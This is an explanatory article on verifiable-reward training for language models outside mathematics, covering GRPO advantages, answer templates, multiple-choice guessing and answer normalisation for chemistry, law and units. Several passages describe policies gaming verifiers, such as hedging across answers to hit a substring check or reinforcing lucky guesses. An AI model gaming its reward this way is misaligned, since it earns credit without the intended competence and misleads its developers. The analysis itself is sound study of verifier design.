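# Verifiable rewards for reasoning outside mathematics: templates, answer normalisation and graded correctness

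## What a verifiable reward is and why one right answer is often missing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models to reason. The model answers a question several times, an automatic check scores each answer, usually by comparing it with a stored correct one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits questions with one short right answer, such as most school arithmetic. Questions in law, chemistry or everyday life often lack one, because answers can be worded in many ways, be partly right, or differ between sensible people. A check designed for arithmetic then rejects good answers and sometimes rewards bad ones.

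Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method its name in *Tülu 3*, a paper on a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI. Developers then usually scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 instructions with constraints a program can test, such as a word limit. For the mathematics problems, the program extracted the final answer and checked that it exactly matched the known answer. On the GSM8K test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model, which had little room to improve, stayed at 93.5%.

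Other groups had trained models by matching answers in mathematics before the method had a name. Lambert and colleagues left more complex checks for later. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers combined such rewards with a training algorithm called GRPO.

### The training loop

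The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers store a reference answer for each question. In each round, the policy samples a group of answers to the same question, normally writing out its reasoning before each one. The verifier, which is either a program with fixed rules or another language model, compares each answer with the reference answer and returns a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce the answers in the group with higher rewards and less likely to produce those with lower rewards.

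GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common way of making that shift. Its predecessor, PPO, which Lambert and colleagues used, trains an extra network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a question, and treats an answer as good or bad relative to the estimate. GRPO does without the extra network. It takes the other answers to the same question as the yardstick, so that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, everything depends on an answer's value relative to its peers. The quantity that expresses this is the advantage. For the answer numbered *i* in a group of *G* answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, it is

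$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean makes above-average answers positive and below-average ones negative. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the result, so that questions with widely spread rewards do not drown out the rest.

Suppose the policy is given the chemistry question "What does the partial oxidation of ethanol give?" and the reference answer is "ethanal". The policy samples four answers, and only one matches.

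| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ethanal | 1 | +1.73 |
| ethanoic acid | 0 | −0.58 |
| ethene | 0 | −0.58 |
| carbon dioxide and water | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one), including the tokens of its reasoning. This makes tokens in the first answer more probable and tokens in the other three less probable. GRPO keeps the change small by capping how much a token's probability ratio can add to one update and by applying a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

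When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share *p* of the group earns the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each unrewarded one has −√(p/(1−p)). A rewarded answer's advantage is 1.73 if one answer in four is rewarded and 3.87 if one in sixteen is. Rare successes get the largest advantages, which is useful on difficult questions, but a rare answer that the verifier rewards by mistake gets the same advantage. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *RePO* (2025) points to this as a limitation of GRPO on questions that are much too easy or much too hard. An overly strict verifier has the same effect when it rejects every answer in a group, including correct ones, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

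### Wrong verdicts and what training does with them

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if an answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Outside mathematics, nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference.

A verifier that misjudges equivalence can fail to reward a right answer (a false negative) or reward a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose the second sample in the table had been "acetaldehyde", another name for ethanal. A correct verifier would reward both "ethanal" and "acetaldehyde", and each would have an advantage of +1. A verifier that requires an exact match would give "acetaldehyde" no reward, and GRPO would penalise it as much as "ethene".

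To count such errors, the designer must first decide what "right" means. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. Most RLVR systems check only the final answer, which is easy to verify.

Training raises only the score that the verifier gives. This score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without the intended improvement, or at its expense. One baseline in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, by Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), uses a rule-based verifier that gives the reward if the reference answer appears in the policy's answer. A policy could satisfy that rule on the chemistry question by replying "ethanal, ethanoic acid or ethene". This reply earns the full reward because it contains the right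 string, but it shows no more knowledge of chemistry than a guess would.

Researchers disagree about how exposed RLVR is to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which presents the method as effectively free of the problem because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi reply that this argument is only partly right, because a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and that statement may fail to capture the intended problem. A program that matches strings of ordinary English provides a much weaker check than a proof checker. Because GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, an error that the policy can reliably reproduce is more dangerous than a random one.

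### Four ways in which correctness stops being binary

The chemistry question has a single right answer with several names. "Ethanal" is the systematic name, "acetaldehyde" the common one, and CH3CHO the structural formula. All three deserve the full reward, and a verifier that accepts only one of them produces false negatives. Better matching fixes this without changing the reward. A program can convert every version into one standard form before comparing them (normalisation), or a verifier model, which is a language model given the reference answer, can recognise that they mean the same thing. Loose matching is risky, though, because C2H4O is a correct molecular formula for ethanal and also for ethylene oxide, a different substance.

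Other answers are partly right, as in this example from law. A shop advertises one coat at one dollar, first come, first served, and the question is whether it must sell to the first customer. The usual rule suggests that it need not. Judge Kimba Wood explained in *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a 1999 ruling that Mark (2024) reprints in *Contracts Class Simulation*, that an advertisement ordinarily invites customers to make an offer, which the shop may decline. A shopkeeper would not normally mean to risk more acceptances than there are goods to sell. However, the rule has an exception for an advertisement that is "clear, definite, and explicit, and leaves nothing open for negotiation". The words "first come, first served" help to bring an advertisement within the exception because they limit who can accept, which removes the danger of too many buyers.

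That wording of the exception comes from Justice Murphy (1957), in the Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store, Inc*. The store had advertised three fur coats, "worth to $100.00", for a dollar each, and a week later a rabbit-fur stole worth $139.50, also for a dollar. Morris Lefkowitz was first at the counter both times, but the store turned him away, citing a house rule that only women could buy. He won $138.50 for the stole, its value less the price. He won nothing for the coats because the advertisement was the only evidence of their value, and "worth to" $100 might mean much less. A careful answer to the one-coat question is therefore "probably yes, as an exception to the usual rule", with the warning that the customer's damages depend on proof of the coat's value.

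Suppose a policy replies, "No, because an advertisement is only an invitation to customers." It has the general rule right but has missed the exception. Better matching cannot help, because the reply and the reference answer differ in substance. The remedy is a reward that allows partial credit. This can be a soft reward, which takes any value from 0 to 1, or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that are each met or failed. GRPO can use such rewards without modification. If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, their advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the half-right answer is reinforced slightly. With a strict 1-or-0 reward, its advantage would have been about −0.58, the same as that of the two wrong answers.

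Some questions have several defensible answers, each of them complete. Someone might keep a spare house key under the doormat, in a flowerpot, with a neighbour or in a small safe. These are different places, so normalisation should not merge them, and it would be odd to give any of them only partial credit. Yet if the reference answer is "under the doormat", GRPO penalises "with a neighbour" as much as "in the oven", and the policy learns to treat the doormat as the only right answer. Developers can address this by storing more than one reference answer and using it in the reward, for example as a set of acceptable answers or a record of how often people give each one.

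Finally, the reference answer can itself be wrong or incomplete, as the Minneapolis fur case illustrates. Koerner (1958), in *Contracts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, distinguishes the failed claim for the coats from the successful one for the stole. Judge Wood's summary of the case, four decades later, quotes only the advertisement for the coats and then says that the court found a contract. An exam writer who worked from that summary could reasonably store "yes, and in *Lefkowitz* the customer recovered the value of his coat" as the reference answer, but the second half would be false. Such errors are common in existing datasets. Gupta and Joshi report one study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a Text2SQL dataset, in which models turn questions into database queries. In another test, the same study collected answers that a model had apparently got wrong and found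 that 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the stored answer was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

If a reference answer is wrong, a better verifier enforces the mistake more reliably. This is misspecification, a fault in how the reward is defined, which remains even if the verifier applies it perfectly. Only correcting the data removes it. Each problem needs a different remedy, so diagnosis matters, and a single question can need more than one remedy. Answers to the legal question can be partly right, its reference answer is easy to get wrong, and two competent lawyers might defend different conclusions because the outcome depends on the parties' intentions and the surrounding circumstances. Partial credit would be the wrong treatment for "acetaldehyde", which is fully correct.

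### How many questions have an answer that rules can check

Before training policies with their own verifier models, Su and colleagues measured how many questions in two large exam collections had a single-term numerical answer that a rule-based verifier could check. One collection holds 773,000 mathematics questions from Chinese educational websites, for pupils from elementary to high school. The other, ExamQA, holds 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects, with medicine, law and economics among the most frequent. The share was 60.3% in the mathematics data and 45.4% in the multi-subject data.

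Mathematics differs less from other subjects in this respect than is usually suggested. About two in five of the mathematics questions also lacked a simple numerical answer. Experts wrote these reference answers for people to read, and many include explanations or cover several sub-questions. In Su and colleagues' held-out test questions, the answers average 33.7 words at elementary level and 53.9 at high school level, compared with one word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH. Much of mathematics' reputation for being easy to check comes from benchmarks like GSM8K and MATH, which have short answers.

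Rules may still work for some of the other 54.6% of the multi-subject questions. A program can match a one-word name or a date, though the count does not include these as single-term numbers. How many questions a program can mark also depends on their format. ExamQA began as a multiple-choice collection, and Su and colleagues removed the wrong options to turn each item into an open question. Before that change, a program could have marked any of the questions, whatever the subject, by comparing letters.

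## Templates that fix the form of questions and answers

A template is a fixed form for a question or its answer, such as multiple choice or a phrase of a few words. It removes most of the different ways to word the same answer. Because a program can mark lettered options in any subject, developers can extend RLVR to new subjects by changing the questions and keeping the same verifier. Some questions lose nothing when put into a template, but others lose the part that needed reasoning.

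### Preparing the questions

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected 588,645 questions from six sources for *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*. A third are mathematics problems. The rest, which they call general-purpose reasoning, cover subjects such as physics, economics and law. Of the general-purpose questions, 99,842 come from the training part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 100,000 from the open-ended collection Natural Reasoning. Language models wrote the other 192,930, all multiple choice, some from textbooks and some from lists of topics. The questions written from topics had no answer key, so Akter and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve each one several times and used the most common answer as the reference. If DeepSeek-R1 gives the same wrong answer most often, that answer becomes the reference.

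The general questions are then either multiple-choice, where the prompt lists the options and the policy picks one, or open-ended, where the prompt contains only the question. Akter and colleagues made MMLU items open-ended by deleting the options. They discarded items that make no sense without options, such as "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?"

Next they removed questions that a rule-based verifier could not mark. They dropped multiple-choice questions whose stored answer was not among the options, and open-ended questions whose reference answer was longer than ten words. They dropped mathematics problems only if they had no answer.

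The policy must write its reasoning between a pair of tags and its final answer in a box. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and the layout is correct, and 0 otherwise. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question, and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and AMC23) and five that each cover many subjects (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, AGIEval and SuperGPQA).

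### Two experiments on templates

Akter and colleagues tested the form of the questions by training one policy on a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended questions and another on the same data with all the options removed. The first averaged 55.66 and the second 56.87. They also tested the form of the answers, using only the general questions, most of which are multiple choice. A policy that had to give both the letter and the text of its chosen option averaged 53.30, and one that gave only the letter averaged 54.50. The two average gains are nearly equal, but the gains on individual benchmarks are very different.

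| Benchmark | Change from removing all options | Change from answering with the letter only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.43 | +1.45 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.45 | +2.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +1.02 | +2.53 |
| AGIEval | −0.69 | +1.45 |
| SuperGPQA | +2.62 | +0.95 |
| MATH-500 | −0.40 | +2.00 |
| AMC23 | +5.00 | −2.50 |
| Average | +1.21 | +1.20 |

The open-ended version did worse on three of the seven benchmarks, although Akter and colleagues write that it did better on nearly all tasks. More than half of its average gain comes from AMC23, which has only about 40 problems, so a rise of five points means two more problems solved. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain is 0.59 points. They attribute the gain to the policy having to reason when it has no options to guess from. That may well be right, but a difference this small and uneven is weak evidence for it.

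The evidence for asking for the option letter alone is stronger. It improved results on six of seven benchmarks, and the loss on AMC23 amounts to a single problem. It probably helped because the verifier required an exact match when the policy had to write out the option's text. Akter and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks the correct option, "(A) Sky is blue", but words it as "the sky is generally blue most times" and so earns no reward. The gain of 1.20 points is roughly the effect of removing such false negatives.

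The answer template also explains most of the advantage that training on mathematics appeared to have over training on the general questions in benchmarks outside mathematics. Akter and colleagues report an average score of 57.82 after training on mathematics alone and 53.30 after training on the general questions alone. The general questions did worse on every benchmark, trailing by 2.05 points on average on the five that are not about mathematics. But that run required the policy to give both the letter and the text of its answer. When only the letter was required, training on the general questions gave an average of 50.95 on those five benchmarks, against 51.23 for mathematics. A gap remains on the two mathematics tests, as one would expect.

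A mix of two parts general questions to one part mathematics worked best. Akter and colleagues claim that blending raised average accuracy by 1.61 points over mathematics alone. But across all seven benchmarks, their results average 58.12 for the blend and 57.82 for mathematics alone, a gain of 0.30. The larger figure matches the average gain on the five non-mathematical benchmarks. The blend lost one point on MATH-500 and five on AMC23, which offsets most of the improvement elsewhere. Blending seems to have made the policy somewhat broader but slightly worse at mathematics.

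### Rewards for guessing

Multiple choice nearly eliminates disputes over wording, but a policy can now be right by luck. Suppose it knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It earns the reward on 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%, of the questions. Guesses account for 15 of those 55 percentage points, so 27% of its rewards are for guesses. More generally, if the policy knows a share *k* of the answers and each question has *n* options,

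$$\text{share of rewards that go to guesses} = \frac{(1-k)/n}{k + (1-k)/n}$$

| Options | Questions rewarded, if the policy knows 40% | Rewards that go to guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% |

Lucky guesses distort rewards most on difficult questions. If a policy can answer only 10% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, 69% of its rewards come from lucky guesses. With GRPO, eight random guesses at a four-option question have a 90% chance of including at least one correct answer, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

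Elimination is a more serious worry than luck, because a policy can repeat it. If three of the four options are obviously silly, the policy can find the fourth without knowing anything about it, and training will make that habit stronger. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put both effects into one formula for the chance that flawed reasoning ends at the right option:

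$$\Pr(\text{right option} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the policy's tendency to favour the right option for bad reasons. Adding options reduces the second term, and more tempting distractors (wrong options) reduce *s*.

To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues had a language model look for answers that combined the right option with flawed reasoning, and people then checked its verdicts. The rate of such answers was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. The choice of distractors also affected training. Guo and colleagues cut ten-option questions down to two, keeping either the distractor that a model chose most often or the one it chose least often. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.22% on a ten-option test after training with the tempting distractors and 49.36% after training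 with the weak ones. Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% and 39.87%. With weak distractors, both models soon got many questions right every time, and their answers became shorter. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw a related pattern outside training. Models told to answer without reasoning could do so much more easily when the question listed candidate answers.

A policy also learns the form of its training questions and answers. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.27% on two-option questions and 52.44% on ten-option questions after training with two options, compared with 76.98% and 58.61% after training with ten. Two-option training also biased the models towards the letters A and B, even on a test that spread the right answers evenly from A to J.

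Akter and colleagues deleted the answer options, but keeping them and replacing the weak distractors may work better. Guo and colleagues tried three ways of turning medical exam questions into open-ended ones and compared them with training on the original options. For Qwen2-7B, none of the three raised the average score above the 40.89% from the original options. For Llama-3.1-8B, they gave between 50.46% and 50.91%, against 49.45%. Replacing the weak distractors gave higher scores than any conversion, at 42.62% for Qwen2-7B and 51.90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

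That last gain needs some caution. When Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the policies trained on the original options averaged only 39.33% and 48.59%. These scores are almost the same as the untrained models' 39.39% and 48.63%, and lower than the same training achieved in the main experiment. The repeat may therefore overstate the benefit of better distractors. A smaller trial on law questions also favoured the better distractors, by 71.05% to 68.32%, but its test set had only about 100 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

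### A choice between two responses

Some tasks, such as writing a poem, have no reference answer from which to build options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies the multiple-choice template to these tasks. It uses about 20,000 examples from existing preference datasets, which store a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. The policy receives the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and picks the better one. A program then checks the chosen letter against the recorded preference, which makes the reward verifiable.

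This template trains the policy to judge responses, but the developers want it to write them. In preliminary runs that used only these choices, the policy's responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding ordinary writing prompts, about a twentieth of a full set, and scoring the results with a reward model. They gave this part a weight of 0.1. Their method therefore still needs a reward model but relies on it much less.

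On seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 after this training, against 37.47 after ordinary training with a reward model. The headline gain of 3.29 points fell to 1.75 when both methods used the same prompts, which is a fairer measure of what the template adds. For a model without built-in reasoning, the gain was only 0.50. The average also combines tests with different scales, and nearly half of the 3.29 points comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41.

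To test whether the policy had simply absorbed the preferences in the data, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without any reasoning about the choice. The DPO model averaged 33.77, barely above the untrained model's 32.66. This suggests that reasoning about the comparison helped, but the DPO model was also trained without the extra writing prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

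Questions with two options also give the verifier very little information, since a policy that guesses is right half the time. In one transcript from the version trained on choices alone, the policy compares two recipes for herb tea. Its reasoning and closing explanation both favour the first recipe, but its final answer is B. A program that reads only the final letter cannot detect this contradiction.

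### Tasks made from ordinary text

Exam questions and preference data are limited, and in 2026 several groups began to make verifiable questions out of ordinary text. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 remove an important passage from a text and write plausible but wrong replacements for it. The model being trained must then pick the original passage from the options. In one example, about the reaction of ammonia with copper sulphate in water, GPT-5 removed the step in which ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. The wrong options included the same reaction with oxide ions. Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 such tasks from mathematics forums, university textbooks and programming problems.

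With as few as three options, most of the mathematics tasks were too easy, because the policy looked for flaws in the wrong options instead of working out the missing step. With nine, over 70% of the tasks produced both successes and failures in 16 attempts, which GRPO needs to learn. In an open-ended version, the policy had to write the missing passage and a language model marked it. The policy failed every time on more than 83% of these tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. Removing the options is therefore not always an improvement, since a policy that can handle the subject may still fail at the form of the task.

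A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving raised its science score by 3.48 points after training on the new tasks, compared with 0.13 points after further training on the older data. A larger model, trained on 180,000 tasks made from web pages about cybersecurity, improved its average score across three tests from 74.55% to 78.99%. More than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test of threat intelligence.

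Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, added a program that checks that the removed passage appears word for word in the source, and they retried or dropped tasks that failed. This check rules out answers that the model paraphrased or invented, but it does not establish that the other options are wrong, which still depends on the model that wrote them. They also mixed in general reasoning data to stop the policy from overfitting to the fill-in format. Adding tasks made from English medical text raised the average score on English medical tests from 51.65% to 56.64% for one 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 51.42% to 52.19% for another.

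Fill-in questions can also do without options if the answer is short enough. In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract a network of named things and their relations from legal, medical and agricultural text. They took chains of three things joined by two relations, hid one of the three, and had a model turn the chain into a sentence with a blank. A rule-based verifier can check the answer, which is the name of the hidden thing. A correct name earns 6 points and a correct layout up to 0.75. Another language model checks the reasoning against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The reasoning can earn up to 1 more point, but only if the name is right.

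In law, the results vary with the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the developer's instruction-tuned version. Their model scored slightly higher on LawBench, a test of legal tasks (55.20% against 54.76%), and the gap was larger on the legal part of CMMLU, a Chinese exam (79.53% against 75.04%). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained more on LawBench, rising from 37.61% to 42.35%.

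### The coat and the key in each template

The question about the coat advertised for one dollar has a qualified answer, and the question about where to keep a spare house key has several good answers. Each template leaves the policy with a different task.

| Template | The one-dollar coat | The spare key |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick "Yes, the shop must sell" from four options | Pick "under the doormat" from four options |
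| Open answer of up to ten words | Write "Yes" | Write "under the doormat" |
| Fill in a name | Complete "A definite advertisement counts as an ___, which the first customer can accept" | Complete "The spare key is under the ___, which lies by the front door" |
| Missing passage with options | Recognise the judge's sentence about the exception | Recognise the hiding place that the writer chose |
| Choice between two responses | Pick the better of two finished opinions | Pick the suggestion that someone preferred |

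If the options for the legal question don't include reasons, a policy that picks "yes" by applying the exception for definite advertisements earns the same reward as one that treats every advertisement as an offer. Adding reasons to the options can partly fix this. For example, "Yes, because every advertisement is an offer" would make a good distractor for "Yes, because this advertisement left nothing open for negotiation". But the policy still only has to recognise the right reason, whereas a lawyer has to think of it. The missing-passage template retains the most legal reasoning, but it has the same limit. In the fill-in version, the advertisement is assumed to be definite, so the policy never has to decide whether the exception applies.

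Templates also leave qualifications out of what is rewarded. A plain "yes" omits both "probably" and the warning about proving damages. When the policy chooses between two responses, both opinions can contain the warning, but the reward depends only on the letter it picks, so it can earn the reward without noticing the warning.

In the key example, multiple choice works well if the options are the doormat, the oven, the bathtub and the dustbin, because only one is sensible. The policy cannot suggest unlisted answers, such as leaving the key with a neighbour. Removing the options makes things worse, because they made the answer unique. The verifier now rejects "with a neighbour", although it is well under ten words. A fill-in sentence has the same weakness, because a flowerpot can stand by the front door too.

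Better distractors can do harm when a question has several good answers. The method of Guo and colleagues looks for options the policy is likely to choose, and the likeliest may be another good answer. They do check for distractors that mean the same as the correct answer, and in 35,000 rounds of generation on 5,000 medical questions the check caught 652, including "thiamine" as a wrong alternative to "vitamin B1". But they instruct the checking model to treat two texts as equivalent only if they are completely identical in meaning. "With a neighbour" and "under the doormat" are not, so if the doormat were marked correct, the neighbour would pass as a wrong answer and training would penalise it.

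### Which questions survive

A template also affects which questions the policy is trained on, because developers drop those that do not fit. The training set therefore represents the part of a subject that suits the verifier, which may differ from the subject as a whole.

Under the ten-word limit, for example, "Probably yes, as an exception to the usual rule" would pass because it has nine words. Adding the warning about damages makes the reference answer too long, so the limit excludes the question. A developer can keep the question by cutting the warning, but then the policy learns that the warning is unnecessary. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a length limit removes qualified answers more often than blunt ones. The limit also does not guarantee that the remaining answers are easy to mark, since few policies would produce those nine words in that order, and comparing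 free-text answers is a separate problem.

Removing the options from multiple-choice questions has a similar effect. In one conversion that Guo and colleagues tested, a language model discards questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", "except", "best describes" or "best explains". It would probably also discard a question about a customer's best argument against the shop. Such questions require the policy to weigh several tenable positions, which is a large part of legal reasoning.

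Lu and colleagues point out that developers usually discard tasks with long or open-ended solutions, such as proofs and medical diagnosis. Their missing-passage tasks bring some of this material back into training, but the policy works from an existing proof with a gap in it and still does not practise writing one from the beginning.

Akter and colleagues also filtered questions by difficulty. When they kept only the general questions that a smaller model had answered wrongly, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 65.84 to 67.99. Harder questions are probably more instructive. But the filter also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Some of the reference answers here were chosen by majority vote, so they could be wrong.

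Tests that have the same form as the training questions can hide all of this. On MMLU-Pro, the blend of general questions and mathematics gave about 21% more correct answers in law than mathematics alone. But MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so a policy could improve on it without becoming more likely to mention the damages. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the benefits extend further, because their policies trained on multiple-choice questions and improved on tests that were mostly in other formats. However, those tests are largely mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final result, so they do not measure whether a policy trained in this way would write a better legal opinion.

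## Extracting an answer and reducing it to a standard form

When a question has no lettered options, the verifier has to compare two pieces of free text. A rule-based verifier finds the final answer in the policy's reply, converts that answer and the reference answer to a standard form, and checks whether the two match.

### From a reply to a verdict

Extracting the answer is easiest when the template makes the policy put it in a box or after the words "Final answer". The program then reads only that text. Without a marker, the program must use a rule that may select the wrong text. For example, a program that takes the first number in a reply would extract "3" instead of "0.75" from "The 3 moles of gas exert a pressure of 0.75 atm". Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to ten points.

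Normalisation can be written as a function *N* that takes an answer and returns its standard form. If *a* is the policy's answer and *a*\* is the reference answer, the reward is

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) = N(a^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*N* groups answers into classes, with two answers in the same class if *N* gives the same result for both. The policy earns the reward for any answer in the reference answer's class. With exact matching, *N* leaves every answer unchanged, so each class has one member. If *N* instead turned every answer into an empty string, all answers would be in one class and any answer would earn the reward.

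The verifier produces false negatives when the classes are so fine that right answers fall outside the reference answer's class, and false positives when they are so coarse that wrong answers fall inside it. Developers usually build *N* from small steps applied in order, such as removing spaces and then replacing synonyms. An extra step at the end can merge classes but cannot split them, so it may fix some false negatives and may create some false positives, but it cannot remove a false positive that an earlier step caused.

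Numerical tolerance doesn't fit this scheme. If a verifier accepts errors of up to 1%, then 101 matches a reference of 100, and 102 matches a reference of 101, but 102 does not match a reference of 100. No division into classes can produce that pattern, so tolerance belongs in the comparison step. Rounding is a true normalisation, but it can separate close values and group more distant ones. For example, rounding to whole numbers separates 2.49 from 2.51 but groups 2.51 with 3.49.

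### Four right answers in one group

Suppose the policy samples four answers to the question about the partial oxidation of ethanol, and all four are right. The reference answer is "ethanal". The table shows the advantage that GRPO gives each answer as the developer adds steps to the normaliser.

| Sampled answer | Exact match | Ignoring case and punctuation | With a list of synonyms | With conversion to a structure |
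|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethanal | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Ethanal. | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.58 | 0 |
| acetaldehyde | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 | 0 |
| CH3CHO | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 | 0 |

Exact matching penalises three right answers. Every advantage in the last column is zero, as it should be, because the policy already answers correctly.

In the columns in between, each improvement to the normaliser helps the answers it covers but increases the penalty on those it misses. The formula CH3CHO falls from −0.58 to −1.73 because it becomes the only apparent failure in a group of successes. A nearly complete normaliser therefore makes fewer mistakes, but GRPO weights each one more heavily.

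A policy could adapt by always writing the systematic name, which would do no harm if every reference answer did the same. But large collections draw on many textbooks and websites, so the next reference may well be "acetic acid" instead of "ethanoic acid". The policy's answer must then match the reference's wording as well as identify the right compound.

### Words, numbers and lists

Question-answering researchers dealt with this problem long before RLVR. SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers released in 2016, came with a scoring script that converts answers to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". It then checks for an exact match with any of several reference answers and also computes a score for overlapping words. Later work on open-ended questions added aliases from databases of people and places.

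Those rules suit short phrases copied from an encyclopedia article, but some of them fail on technical answers. Removing articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Removing punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and −5 into 5. Lowercasing removes the difference between CO, which is carbon monoxide, and Co, which is cobalt. SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text, uses capitals for ordinary carbon atoms and lowercase letters for those in aromatic rings, so lowercasing C1CCCCC1 changes cyclohexane into benzene.

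Matching synonyms requires a list, because no spelling rule can connect "ethanal" with "acetaldehyde". Allowing for small spelling mistakes is a poor substitute, because it could accept "ethanol", which differs from "ethanal" by one letter but is the substance the reaction starts from.

Numbers that come from measurement or rounding need a tolerance, but a fixed tolerance that is reasonable for a pressure can accept a wrong count or case number. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a verifier that accepts relative errors of up to 0.0001. For an answer that is one too high, the relative error is 1 divided by the reference answer, which falls to 0.0001 when the reference is 10,000. The verifier rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards.

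A verifier must convert answers to the same unit before comparing them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Pressures are harder because the converted values have to be rounded. One atmosphere is 101.325 kilopascals, so 0.75 atm is 75.99 kPa, which a student would write as 76 kPa. The relative difference is about 0.00008, so Xin's verifier would accept the answer if something else converted the units first. But 0.8 atm is 81.06 kPa, and a student who rounds that to 81 kPa is off by 0.0007 and would fail. A tolerance based on the number of significant figures would accept both. The choice of standard unit also affects the relative error. An error of one degree at 20 °C is 5% on the Celsius scale but 0.3% in kelvins. Deleting units is the worst option because it treats 0.75 atm and 0.75 kPa as equal.

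For a list whose order doesn't matter, the program can split the answer into items, normalise each one and sort them. Splitting at commas works for "iron, copper, zinc" but breaks the name 2,3-dimethylbutane in two. Lists whose order matters, such as the steps of a synthesis, shouldn't be sorted. Dates have a standard form, year-month-day, but 03/04/2025 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so the correct conversion depends on which convention the writer followed.

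Some scientific outputs have no obvious standard form. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of 200 outputs from scientific programs. All six wrongly rejected outputs were three-dimensional surfaces that had the same shape as the reference but were divided differently into small flat pieces. Two of the wrongly accepted outputs were circuit values that differed from the reference by one unit and fell within the tolerance.

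### Molecules and the ether0 model

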